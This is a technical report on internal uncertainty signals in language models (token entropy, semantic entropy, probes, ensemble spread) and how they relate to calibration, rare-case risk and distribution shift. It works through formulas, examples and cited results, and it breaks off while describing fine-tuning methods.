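# Internal uncertainty in language models and its relation to calibration, tail risk and distribution shift

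## Internal uncertainty, calibration, tail risk and distribution shift defined

A large language model generates text by computing, at each step, a probability for every possible next token, or piece of text. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers look for internal uncertainty signals, which are numbers people use to judge how likely an answer is to be wrong. These signals come from the model's token probabilities, hidden states or attention, or from disagreement among several versions of the model. A system with a good signal could withhold a doubtful answer, look the matter up or pass the question to a person.

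How much people can rely on an internal uncertainty signal depends on how it relates to calibration, tail risk and distribution shift. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Tail risk is the risk from rare cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to fit a model or signal and the inputs it is later applied to.

### From text to token probabilities

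A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Every one of these components reads the current vector and adds an update to it. The running total at layer $\ell$ is the hidden state:

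$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, $z_v$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

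The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the system always takes the most likely token, the same question gives the same answer every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answers can differ, and how much they differ can indicate how uncertain the model is.

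*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places along this path where uncertainty can appear: the updates that individual components write, the hidden state that sums them, the distribution over tokens, and the distribution over meanings, which groups answers that mean the same thing. Each stage is a function of the one before it, and each step loses information. Summing the updates hides which component wrote what. Normalising discards the length of the hidden-state vector. Grouping by meaning discards the wording and requires an outside judge to decide which answers mean the same thing.

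The information lost between an earlier observation point and a later one may or may not matter. Liang and colleagues give two examples from a small model. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so the distribution over meanings looked certain, but the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token distribution was spread over many phrasings of a single stance, so it looked uncertain even though the meaning was settled. An earlier observation point always contains at least as much information as a later one, but a practical method may not be able to extract it.

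### The main signals

**Output confidence** is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For a multiple-choice question it is simply the largest probability among the options. For longer answers the raw product shrinks with length: ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35. A common remedy, which Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used for their comparison of 80 models, is the geometric mean over the $n$ tokens:

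$$\text{conf}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

In the example this gives back 0.9.

**Token entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position, whichever token it ends up writing:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

It is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over the tokens of an answer.

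**Semantic entropy** applies the same formula to meanings. In the method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the model answers a question several times, and a second model puts two answers in the same group when each entails the other. With $p(c \mid x)$ for the total probability of group $c$,

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

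Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" with equal probability. Entropy over the strings is $\log 3$, about 1.1 in natural logarithms, but semantic entropy is 0 because it groups answers by meaning and all three mean the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example. Under one prompt, "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15. Under a reworded prompt, they have 0.20 and 0.40, so the total probability of the urgent meaning is 0.60 in both cases. A simpler variant of semantic entropy replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group. It needs only the text of the answers, so it is a borderline measure of "internal" uncertainty.

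A **probe score** comes from a small classifier that someone trains on hidden states, with labels recording whether the model's answer was right. In the simplest version the probe learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and its score is

$$s(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The score can be read as a probability of being correct only to the extent that the training questions resemble the questions it is later used on. Token entropy does not depend on training questions in the same way, because it needs no labels.

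**Ensemble spread** compares several models, or several versions of one model with slightly different parameters. With $M$ members, $p_m$ for the distribution from member $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average,

$$\text{spread} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

Suppose an ensemble has two members and the question is yes-or-no. If one member gives "yes" probability 1 and the other gives it 0, the average is 0.5 and the spread takes its largest value, $\log 2$, although neither member's prediction is uncertain. If both give 0.5, the average is still 0.5 but the spread is 0. Training several full-size language models is expensive, so most work on language-model ensembles varies a small set of added parameters instead.

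Stated confidence is text a model generates to report its confidence in its answer, either as a number or through hedging words such as "probably". Dixon treats the number a model prints and the probability it assigns to a phrase as separate measurements, and does not assume they are equal. A model can print "70%" because round percentages are common in its training text. This report uses stated confidence as a comparison for the internal signals.

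### Noise and lack of knowledge

The usual theory divides uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no additional context or training data would allow a better forecast than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. For example, a model trained mainly on English will have high epistemic uncertainty in a language with few written sources. Language also allows variation that doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may have the answer and still produce many valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally good.

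The formula for ensemble spread splits total entropy into the members' average entropy and their disagreement. A common reading treats the average entropy as noise and the disagreement as lack of knowledge, but this reading is disputed for language models, partly because of a problem that predates them. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy, so, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues, the line between the two kinds of uncertainty exists only within a chosen model of the situation.

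Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, add that the standard definitions contradict one another. A learner might have narrowed the possibilities to two, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses left. A third definition, distance from the training data, can't be applied without knowing where the data lay. Epistemic uncertainty is also hard to separate in practice from aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible kind. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The case they plot is an ensemble of image classifiers, so it applies to language models only by analogy. Their point about conversation is more directly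 relevant. An ambiguous question looks like irreducible noise until the system asks the user what they meant.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops the division as often unclear and, for many applications, irrelevant. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it too crude for language models but keeps it as a conceptual starting point. The division still has a practical use in testing entropy as an uncertainty signal. High entropy may be entirely appropriate for an ambiguous question, and a test that counts every high-entropy answer as a suspected error will penalise the signal for it.

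### Calibration and ranking

Let $s$ be a confidence score between 0 and 1. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made this definition and its usual approximation standard in deep learning. The approximation sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by their score and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers, with accuracy $a_m$ and average score $\bar s_m$, the expected calibration error is

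$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m \,\lvert a_m - \bar s_m \rvert$$

A variant, the maximum calibration error, takes the worst bin in place of the average.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUROC applies directly to signals such as entropy that are not probabilities, once their sign is reversed. The Brier score mixes the two concerns. With $c_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

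$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c_i)^2$$

and lower is better.

Confidence scores can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five right with a score of 0.99 each and five wrong with a score of 0.95 each. Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. With ten equal-width bins, all the scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where average confidence is 0.97 and accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is 0.47. If all ten answers instead have a score of 0.5, confidence equals accuracy and ECE is 0, but AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same score.

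| Scores | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.95 for wrong ones | 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The useless constant gets the better Brier score because the measure heavily penalises high confidence in wrong answers. Yet the scores in the top row are more useful. Anyone with a few labelled examples from the same source could map 0.99 to "right" and 0.95 to "wrong" and repair the calibration completely, but no remapping can make a constant informative. The example is artificial, but Tao and colleagues found a similar gap across their 80 models, where good calibration did not necessarily bring good ranking of errors.

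Temperature scaling is the simplest such repair. It divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$s = \max_v \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers confidence. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most probable. Changing $T$ doesn't change the model's top choice, so accuracy stays the same. Tuning $T$ alone cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method assumes that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution.

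The four observation points can be compared by AUROC. Liang and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The classifier for meanings used features of 20 sampled answers and the model's main answer. The classifier for each earlier point used that point's features and those of all later points.

| AUROC for correctness, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
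|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token distributions | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Distributions over meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

Reading further inside the model helps modestly on TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for short factual answers. It hardly helps on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where each answer is a single letter and there is little wording that could be lost. The table measures only ranking, and these results are for trained classifiers. The established signals that Liang and colleagues tested, including semantic entropy, scored no higher than the classifier at the same point.

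### Three meanings of tail risk

The word "tail" covers problems that need different evidence.

Rare inputs are questions of a kind that seldom occurs in training or use, such as questions about an obscure person or in a language with little written text. They form a tail because they are improbable. The model may still answer them correctly, and its signal may still be accurate.

Confident errors are wrong answers for which the uncertainty signal is low. They can occur on common inputs. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors, where the answer changes from one sample to the next, from consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions. When a model has learned a misconception, it gives the same wrong answer in most samples, so semantic entropy is low, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not suit such errors. Some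 confident errors are compatible with perfect calibration. Among 1,000 answers with a confidence score of 0.99, ten are expected to be wrong. It is therefore useful to compare the error rate above a chosen confidence level with the rate that the scores imply.

Very improbable failures are harmful outputs that occur perhaps once in a million queries. Ordinary testing will usually miss them. If failures occur independently at that rate, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of showing none, and a test needs about three million queries to have a 95% chance of showing at least one. A deployed system may answer that many queries in a short time. Assessing this risk requires estimating a small probability, which is different from scoring individual answers.

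ECE is a poor guide to all of these. It weights each bin by its share of answers, so a group that makes up 1% of answers and is overconfident by 90 percentage points adds less than 0.01 to the total. The maximum calibration error would reveal this overconfidence only if the group had its own bin.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Let $x$ be an input and let $c$ indicate whether the model's answer to it is correct. The data used to fit a probe or a temperature have a joint distribution, $P(x, c) = P(c \mid x)\,P(x)$, and either or both factors can change.

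In an input shift, $P(x)$ changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given input stays the same. Even this mild shift can break calibration. Suppose half the answers with a score of 0.8 are to history questions and half are to law questions, and 90% of the history answers and 70% of the law answers are right. The score is calibrated on the mixture, but a law firm that asks the same system only law questions gets 70% accuracy at a score of 0.8.

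A shift in label frequencies changes the overall share of right answers but not the distribution of scores among right answers or among wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right at first and a score of 0.8 is calibrated, so that this score is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If only a fifth of answers are right in the new setting, then by Bayes' rule, only half of the answers scored 0.8 are right. AUROC stays the same because it depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers compare, not on how many there are of each.

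The correct answer to the same input can also change, as when an election changes who holds an office. An unchanged model given the same question computes the same hidden states and gives the same confident reply, which is now false. No signal computed from that input alone can reveal the change.

Real shifts mix these kinds. Moving from trivia to medicine changes the inputs and the error rate, and may also change the hidden states so that a probe's learned direction no longer tracks correctness. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated under shift. This result does not show how a particular internal signal behaves, because a signal can become miscalibrated and still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

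### The three links to be tested

An internal uncertainty signal is calibrated when answers with the same signal value are correct as often as that value implies. Entropy and ensemble spread are not probabilities, so this definition applies to them only after their values have been mapped to probabilities. A high AUROC is evidence that the signal carries enough information about correctness to make fitting such a mapping worthwhile.

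Averages over a test set are weak evidence of a link between internal uncertainty and tail risk. To show the link, a study has to report results on rare inputs, count the errors that remain among confident answers, or check an estimate of a tiny failure probability against a known value. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others.

To test how an internal uncertainty signal behaves under distribution shift, the researcher trains the probe or chooses the temperature on one distribution, then measures both ranking and calibration on another without refitting. Refitting on the new data would instead test whether the signal still contains usable information once labels from the new setting are available.

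## What theory guarantees about calibration, and where the guarantee stops

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token in a large body of text. This procedure doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, yet a model with only this training, called a base model, often has well-calibrated token probabilities. A fairly good explanation for this also shows where we should expect calibration to fail.

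### Why minimising log loss favours calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next. Suppose that in some set of contexts a model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, but that token comes next only 60% of the time. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the average loss in those contexts is

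$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.673. Log loss is called "proper" because its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

The true probabilities minimise the loss over all possible predictors, but training searches a restricted family that probably doesn't contain them, so this fact alone doesn't show that trained models are calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) relies on a weaker condition. It proves that if no smooth adjustment of a predictor's outputs would lower its loss by much, the predictor is close to calibrated, and that the converse also holds. So a model can be calibrated even when it is far from the best possible predictor.

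Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give what may be the simplest version of the argument. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Let $p(A)$ be the share of real text that falls in $A$, and $\hat p(A)$ the share of the model's own output that does. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

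$$L(s) = -p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If the model produces texts in $A$ too often, a factor slightly below 1 lowers the loss. The loss can only be at a minimum when the two shares agree. Kalai and colleagues use the size of the gap, $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, as their measure of miscalibration. It is a weak measure, since it checks a single threshold, and a model that gave every text the same probability would pass.

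The remaining assumption is that training finds corrections this simple, and it doesn't always. Guo and colleagues could repair their image classifier by tuning one temperature, a very simple correction that training had missed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between image classifiers and language models to how people train them. People who build image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on held-out data has begun to rise, while language-model developers watch that loss and stop before it rises.

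### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated token probabilities are enough for a multiple-choice question, where one token is the whole answer. For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and define semantic confidence as the share of samples in the largest group. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group's answer is right.

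Suppose that on questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the largest group is right only 60% of the time. The correction is then to lower the probability of every answer in the largest group, whatever its wording. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the semantic confidence and $\tau$ for any function that sets the size of the correction,

$$p'(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\tau(\pi)} \ \text{ if } y \text{ is in the largest group,} \qquad p'(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

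Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this form would lower its log loss. The proof holds for any way of grouping answers.

This correction is difficult because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final meaning, it has to change the probability of the first token, when the answer might still turn out to be "Paris", "It's Paris" or something else. A second theorem shows that a small additional circuit can produce the corrected token probabilities if the chance of ending up in the largest group is easy to compute at each point in the answer, including before the first token. The circuit needs only a forecast of the model's own answer, not the right answer.

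Two steps in the argument are still conjectures. The first is that pretraining makes every correction a model could easily learn. The second is that training can find any correction that a small circuit can represent. Nakkiran and colleagues cite or prove weaker versions of both.

The theory predicts good semantic calibration for base models that answer directly. It predicts poorer calibration when a model reasons step by step on hard mathematics, because the model then has difficulty predicting its final answer from the question alone. The theory gives no guarantee for models trained with reinforcement learning, which optimises something other than log loss.

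Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on four question-answering datasets, drawing 50 answers per question. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 answers was often much lower than its accuracy.

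Researchers tested the mechanism more directly by training small adapters, which are sets of added parameters, to forecast the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were forecast more accurately tended to be better calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism well, but a correlation across models from one family (Qwen2.5) and one dataset can't rule out other explanations.

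The argument applies only to data that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. It also requires the no-easy-correction assumption to hold separately on each dataset where they measure calibration.

### Calibration is an average

The corrections in the theorem depend only on the confidence. They can lower every 0.7 to 0.6, but they cannot do so for only one kind of question. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds on average over all the answers that share a confidence level.

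Suppose a model gives a million answers, each with a confidence of 0.99, and 990,000 are right, so its calibration is perfect. Suppose also that 100 of the inputs are critical, such as questions about a dangerous drug interaction, and the model gets them all wrong. Those are only 100 of the 10,000 errors expected at that confidence. If the model had got all 100 right instead, accuracy would have been 99.01% and ECE would have risen from 0 to 0.0001.

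Training provides only a weak signal for correcting this. Suppose a predictor forecasts the probability that each of the million answers is right and is scored by log loss. If it always forecasts 0.99, its average loss is 0.056 per answer. Recognising all 100 critical errors in advance would reduce the loss by about 4.6 on each of them, but averaged over the million answers, the reduction is under 0.0005, less than 1% of the average loss.

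Averages also fail under an input shift. Suppose every answer has a confidence of 0.9, and accuracy is 0.95 on easy inputs and 0.45 on hard ones. With 90% easy inputs, overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$$

and the score is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of easy and hard inputs, accuracy is 0.70 and the same score is 20 percentage points too high.

The incentive is much larger here. On the original mix, a predictor that could tell easy inputs from hard ones, and assigned them 0.95 and 0.45 respectively, would cut its loss from 0.325 to 0.247. If a model can learn to tell them apart, log loss strongly rewards doing so, and the resulting scores would stay calibrated when the mix changes. The loss-based argument therefore gives some reason to expect calibration on large, recognisable groups of inputs, but very little on small ones.

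### When reweighting repairs calibration after a shift

If the old data include both kinds of input, it may be possible to correct the score without any labels from the new setting. Let $p(x)$ be the old distribution of inputs and $q(x)$ the new one, and weight each old example by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. For any measure of error $\ell$ that depends on the input and on whether the answer was correct, $c$,

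$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ell(x,c)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[w(x)\,\ell(x,c)\right]$$

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies this identity to the loss used to fit a calibration. In the example above, easy inputs get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and hard inputs get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracy on the old data is 0.70, so the calibration should map the score of 0.9 to 0.7.

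*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) states the two conditions this depends on:

- **Overlapping support.** Inputs that are common in the new setting must have occurred with non-negligible probability in the old one, so that the weights stay bounded. If the old data had no hard questions, there would be nothing to give extra weight to.
- **Unchanged answer given the input.** The chance that the answer to a particular input is correct must be the same in both settings. The condition applies to inputs and not to scores. In the example, accuracy at a score of 0.9 falls from 0.90 to 0.70 even though accuracy on each kind of input stays put.

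Even when the old and new data technically overlap enough, a small overlap makes the estimate less precise. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 labelled answers from the 90/10 mix are about as informative as 360 from the 50/50 mix. If hard inputs had made up only 1% of the old data, the 1,000 answers would be about as informative as 40 from the 50/50 mix.

The weights also have to be known or estimated. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves an approximate calibration guarantee for known weights, and a guarantee in the limit of large samples for suitably estimated ones. If the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily badly, it calls the problem "hopeless". This is a limitation for language models because the ratio of two densities over free-form text is difficult to estimate.

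A shift in label frequencies needs a different repair. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible predictor for the old data becomes miscalibrated when the frequencies change. Here the weights belong to the outcomes. In the earlier example, where the share of right answers fell from a half to a fifth, "right" gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and "wrong" a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A score of 0.8 then becomes

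$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 1.6} = 0.5$$

Correcting for one kind of shift when the other has occurred will generally give the wrong answer, and unlabelled data alone may not be enough to tell which kind it is.

### Calibration on several domains at once

Reweighting requires some knowledge of the new setting. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) ask what can be done in advance, with labelled data from several domains but none from the one where the classifier will be used. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may look calibrated on the pooled data, but it is probably relying on something that differs between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays.

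A classifier calibrated separately on every training domain is provably invariant across them, so a given score corresponds to the same frequency of positive cases in each. Conversely, a single remapping of an invariant classifier's scores is enough to calibrate it on all of those domains. A classifier calibrated on each domain is also calibrated on any mixture of them, so a score calibrated separately on easy and hard inputs would stay calibrated if their proportions changed.

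Guarantees beyond mixtures require much stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues analyse linear classifiers on features that follow Gaussian distributions. Some features are spurious, meaning their relation to the label varies by domain. They assume that there are no hidden variables and that the domain has no direct effect on the label. If there are $d$ spurious features and more than $2d$ training domains, and these domains differ from one another in a sufficiently general way, any linear classifier calibrated on all of them must give the spurious features zero weight. It is then calibrated on every unseen domain of the same type.

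The number of domains the theorem requires is a problem for probes on language models. If 1,000 dimensions of a hidden state were spurious, the theorem would apply only with more than 2,000 training domains. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a calibrated score is informative. If every domain has the same share of positive cases, a constant score equal to that share is calibrated on all of them. I take the result mainly as a reason to check calibration on each domain separately, since a failure on one domain is a warning that pooled data can hide.

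### Why calibrated base models get rare facts wrong

For some kinds of fact, good calibration guarantees a minimum number of errors. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where, which follow no rule that a model could learn. They make the setting as favourable as possible: the training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one such fact, and the model generates text without a prompt.

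The argument starts from an estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the training documents state a fact that occurs nowhere else, about 20% of further documents from the same source would state a fact missing from the training data.

A calibrated model has to reflect this. If it gave no probability to unseen statements, it would be miscalibrated, because true unseen statements do keep turning up. But it has no means of telling the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to falsehoods. With $n$ training documents, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

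$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,\lvert\text{facts}\rvert}{\lvert\text{possible falsehoods}\rvert} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose that 200,000 of a million documents each state a fact seen only once, that miscalibration is 0.03, and that there are 100,000 possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.03 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.16, so at least 16% of the model's statements of this kind are false.

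This simple form assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. It does not explain the errors that models make on facts that occur many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic.

"Calibration" here compares how often a model generates statements with how often they occur in real text, not confidence with correctness. The difference matters for uncertainty signals because the bound forces the model to make errors, but not to make them with high confidence. For example, a base model asked for a birthday it has never seen might spread its probability over all 365 dates. Any date it produces will probably be wrong, but output confidence will be low and entropy high.

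Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts and to models that can reply "I don't know". They use the model's own probabilities to classify responses as valid or invalid, on a test set that is half valid responses and half random errors. Apart from small correction terms and $\delta$, the model's error rate in generation is at least twice its error rate on this classification task. Anything that makes valid and invalid responses hard to tell apart therefore causes errors in generation, whether it is a missing fact or a model too simple for the task.

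For arbitrary facts, the paper recovers a lower bound on the error rate based on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose prompt receives a substantive answer only once. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per birthday and 100 million training examples, the error rate is at least about 18% minus $\delta$. The paper also shows that an efficient algorithm can produce a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate of about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

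Some systems can still avoid errors entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their theorem implies that this system must be miscalibrated in their sense.

A model can't avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration, however. Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework depends on whether a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model must innovate to hallucinate, and if it innovates it will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Their bounds also don't depend on the size of the training set. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, the original bound became uninformative for a large enough training set, which left open the possibility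 that more data would prevent hallucination. However, the framework counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a true discovery would count as a hallucination.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes from the original bound that simple counts from the training data are enough to estimate a sufficiently well-calibrated model's hallucination rate, and that the long tail of the data drives that rate.

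### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

The theory so far concerns the probability of an outcome, but a learner can also be unsure what that probability is. Someone who has seen one head and one tail and someone who has seen half a million of each would both put the chance of heads at 0.5, but only the second has good grounds for it. Some researchers have tried to capture this difference by training a single network to output a distribution $Q$ over possible probabilities $\theta$. A wide $Q$ is supposed to mean a lack of knowledge.

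Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that minimising a loss does not reward honest reports of this kind. The obvious loss is the average of an ordinary loss $L$ over $Q$. For log loss and other convex losses,

$$L\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\theta],\, y\bigr) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\bigl[L(\theta, y)\bigr]$$

so replacing $Q$ with a single point at its mean never increases the loss. After one head and one tail, the best $Q$ puts all its weight on exactly 0.5, just as it does after a million tosses. The underlying trouble is that the data contain outcomes, which reveal frequencies, but no sample of $\theta$ values. The coin has one fixed $\theta$, so there is no true $Q$ to learn.

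A common remedy adds a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for departing from a uniform $Q$. The reported uncertainty then depends on $\lambda$. In simulations with ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found an entropy of 0 for $\lambda = 0.00001$, which would indicate total certainty, and an entropy of 9.96 out of a maximum of 9.97 for $\lambda = 10$, which would indicate almost total ignorance. The amount of evidence was the same in both cases.

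Bengs and colleagues supported this with three theorems. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that two of the proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a single point to 0, when it is minus infinity. As a result, the theorem that a small positive $\lambda$ makes the learner too certain from the start no longer holds. The theorem for no penalty still holds, and Shen and colleagues replace the one for large penalties with a stronger result. They show that for a broad class of these methods, and for any positive $\lambda$, training pulls $Q$ towards a fixed target that doesn't depend on the number of examples. For a fair coin with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a uniform starting point, the target is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 6. Its standard deviation is 0.14, however many tosses the network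 is trained on.

The main conclusion therefore has better proofs, but it applies only to networks that learn a distribution over probabilities in this way. It doesn't apply to a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct, because that probe learns an ordinary probability from ordinary labels.

Shen and colleagues trace the failure to the use of a single model. They instead train an ensemble on different random subsets of the data, then train one network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions. On image-classification tests, this was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions, but it requires training the extra models. The method relies on the models coming to agree on familiar inputs while continuing to disagree on unfamiliar ones, which Shen and colleagues assume but do not prove.

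## How well internal signals match correctness on familiar test data

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true and used the probability of the word "True" as a confidence score. Researchers now call this score P(True) and use it as a standard baseline. Base models are generally well calibrated, but post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes their calibration worse. Researchers often cite the same paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) for this contrast, which Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense set out to explain in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

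### What post-training does to confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They treated the probability of each of the four options as a separate forecast, so their ECE also counts the options a model rejects. ECE averaged 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the instruction-tuned ones. Adding the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the assistant's, raised the instruction-tuned average to 0.220. Average accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%. Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model.

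Instruction tuning here means everything the developers did after pretraining, so this comparison can't identify the step that does the harm. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** minimises log loss on example answers, as pretraining does on ordinary text.
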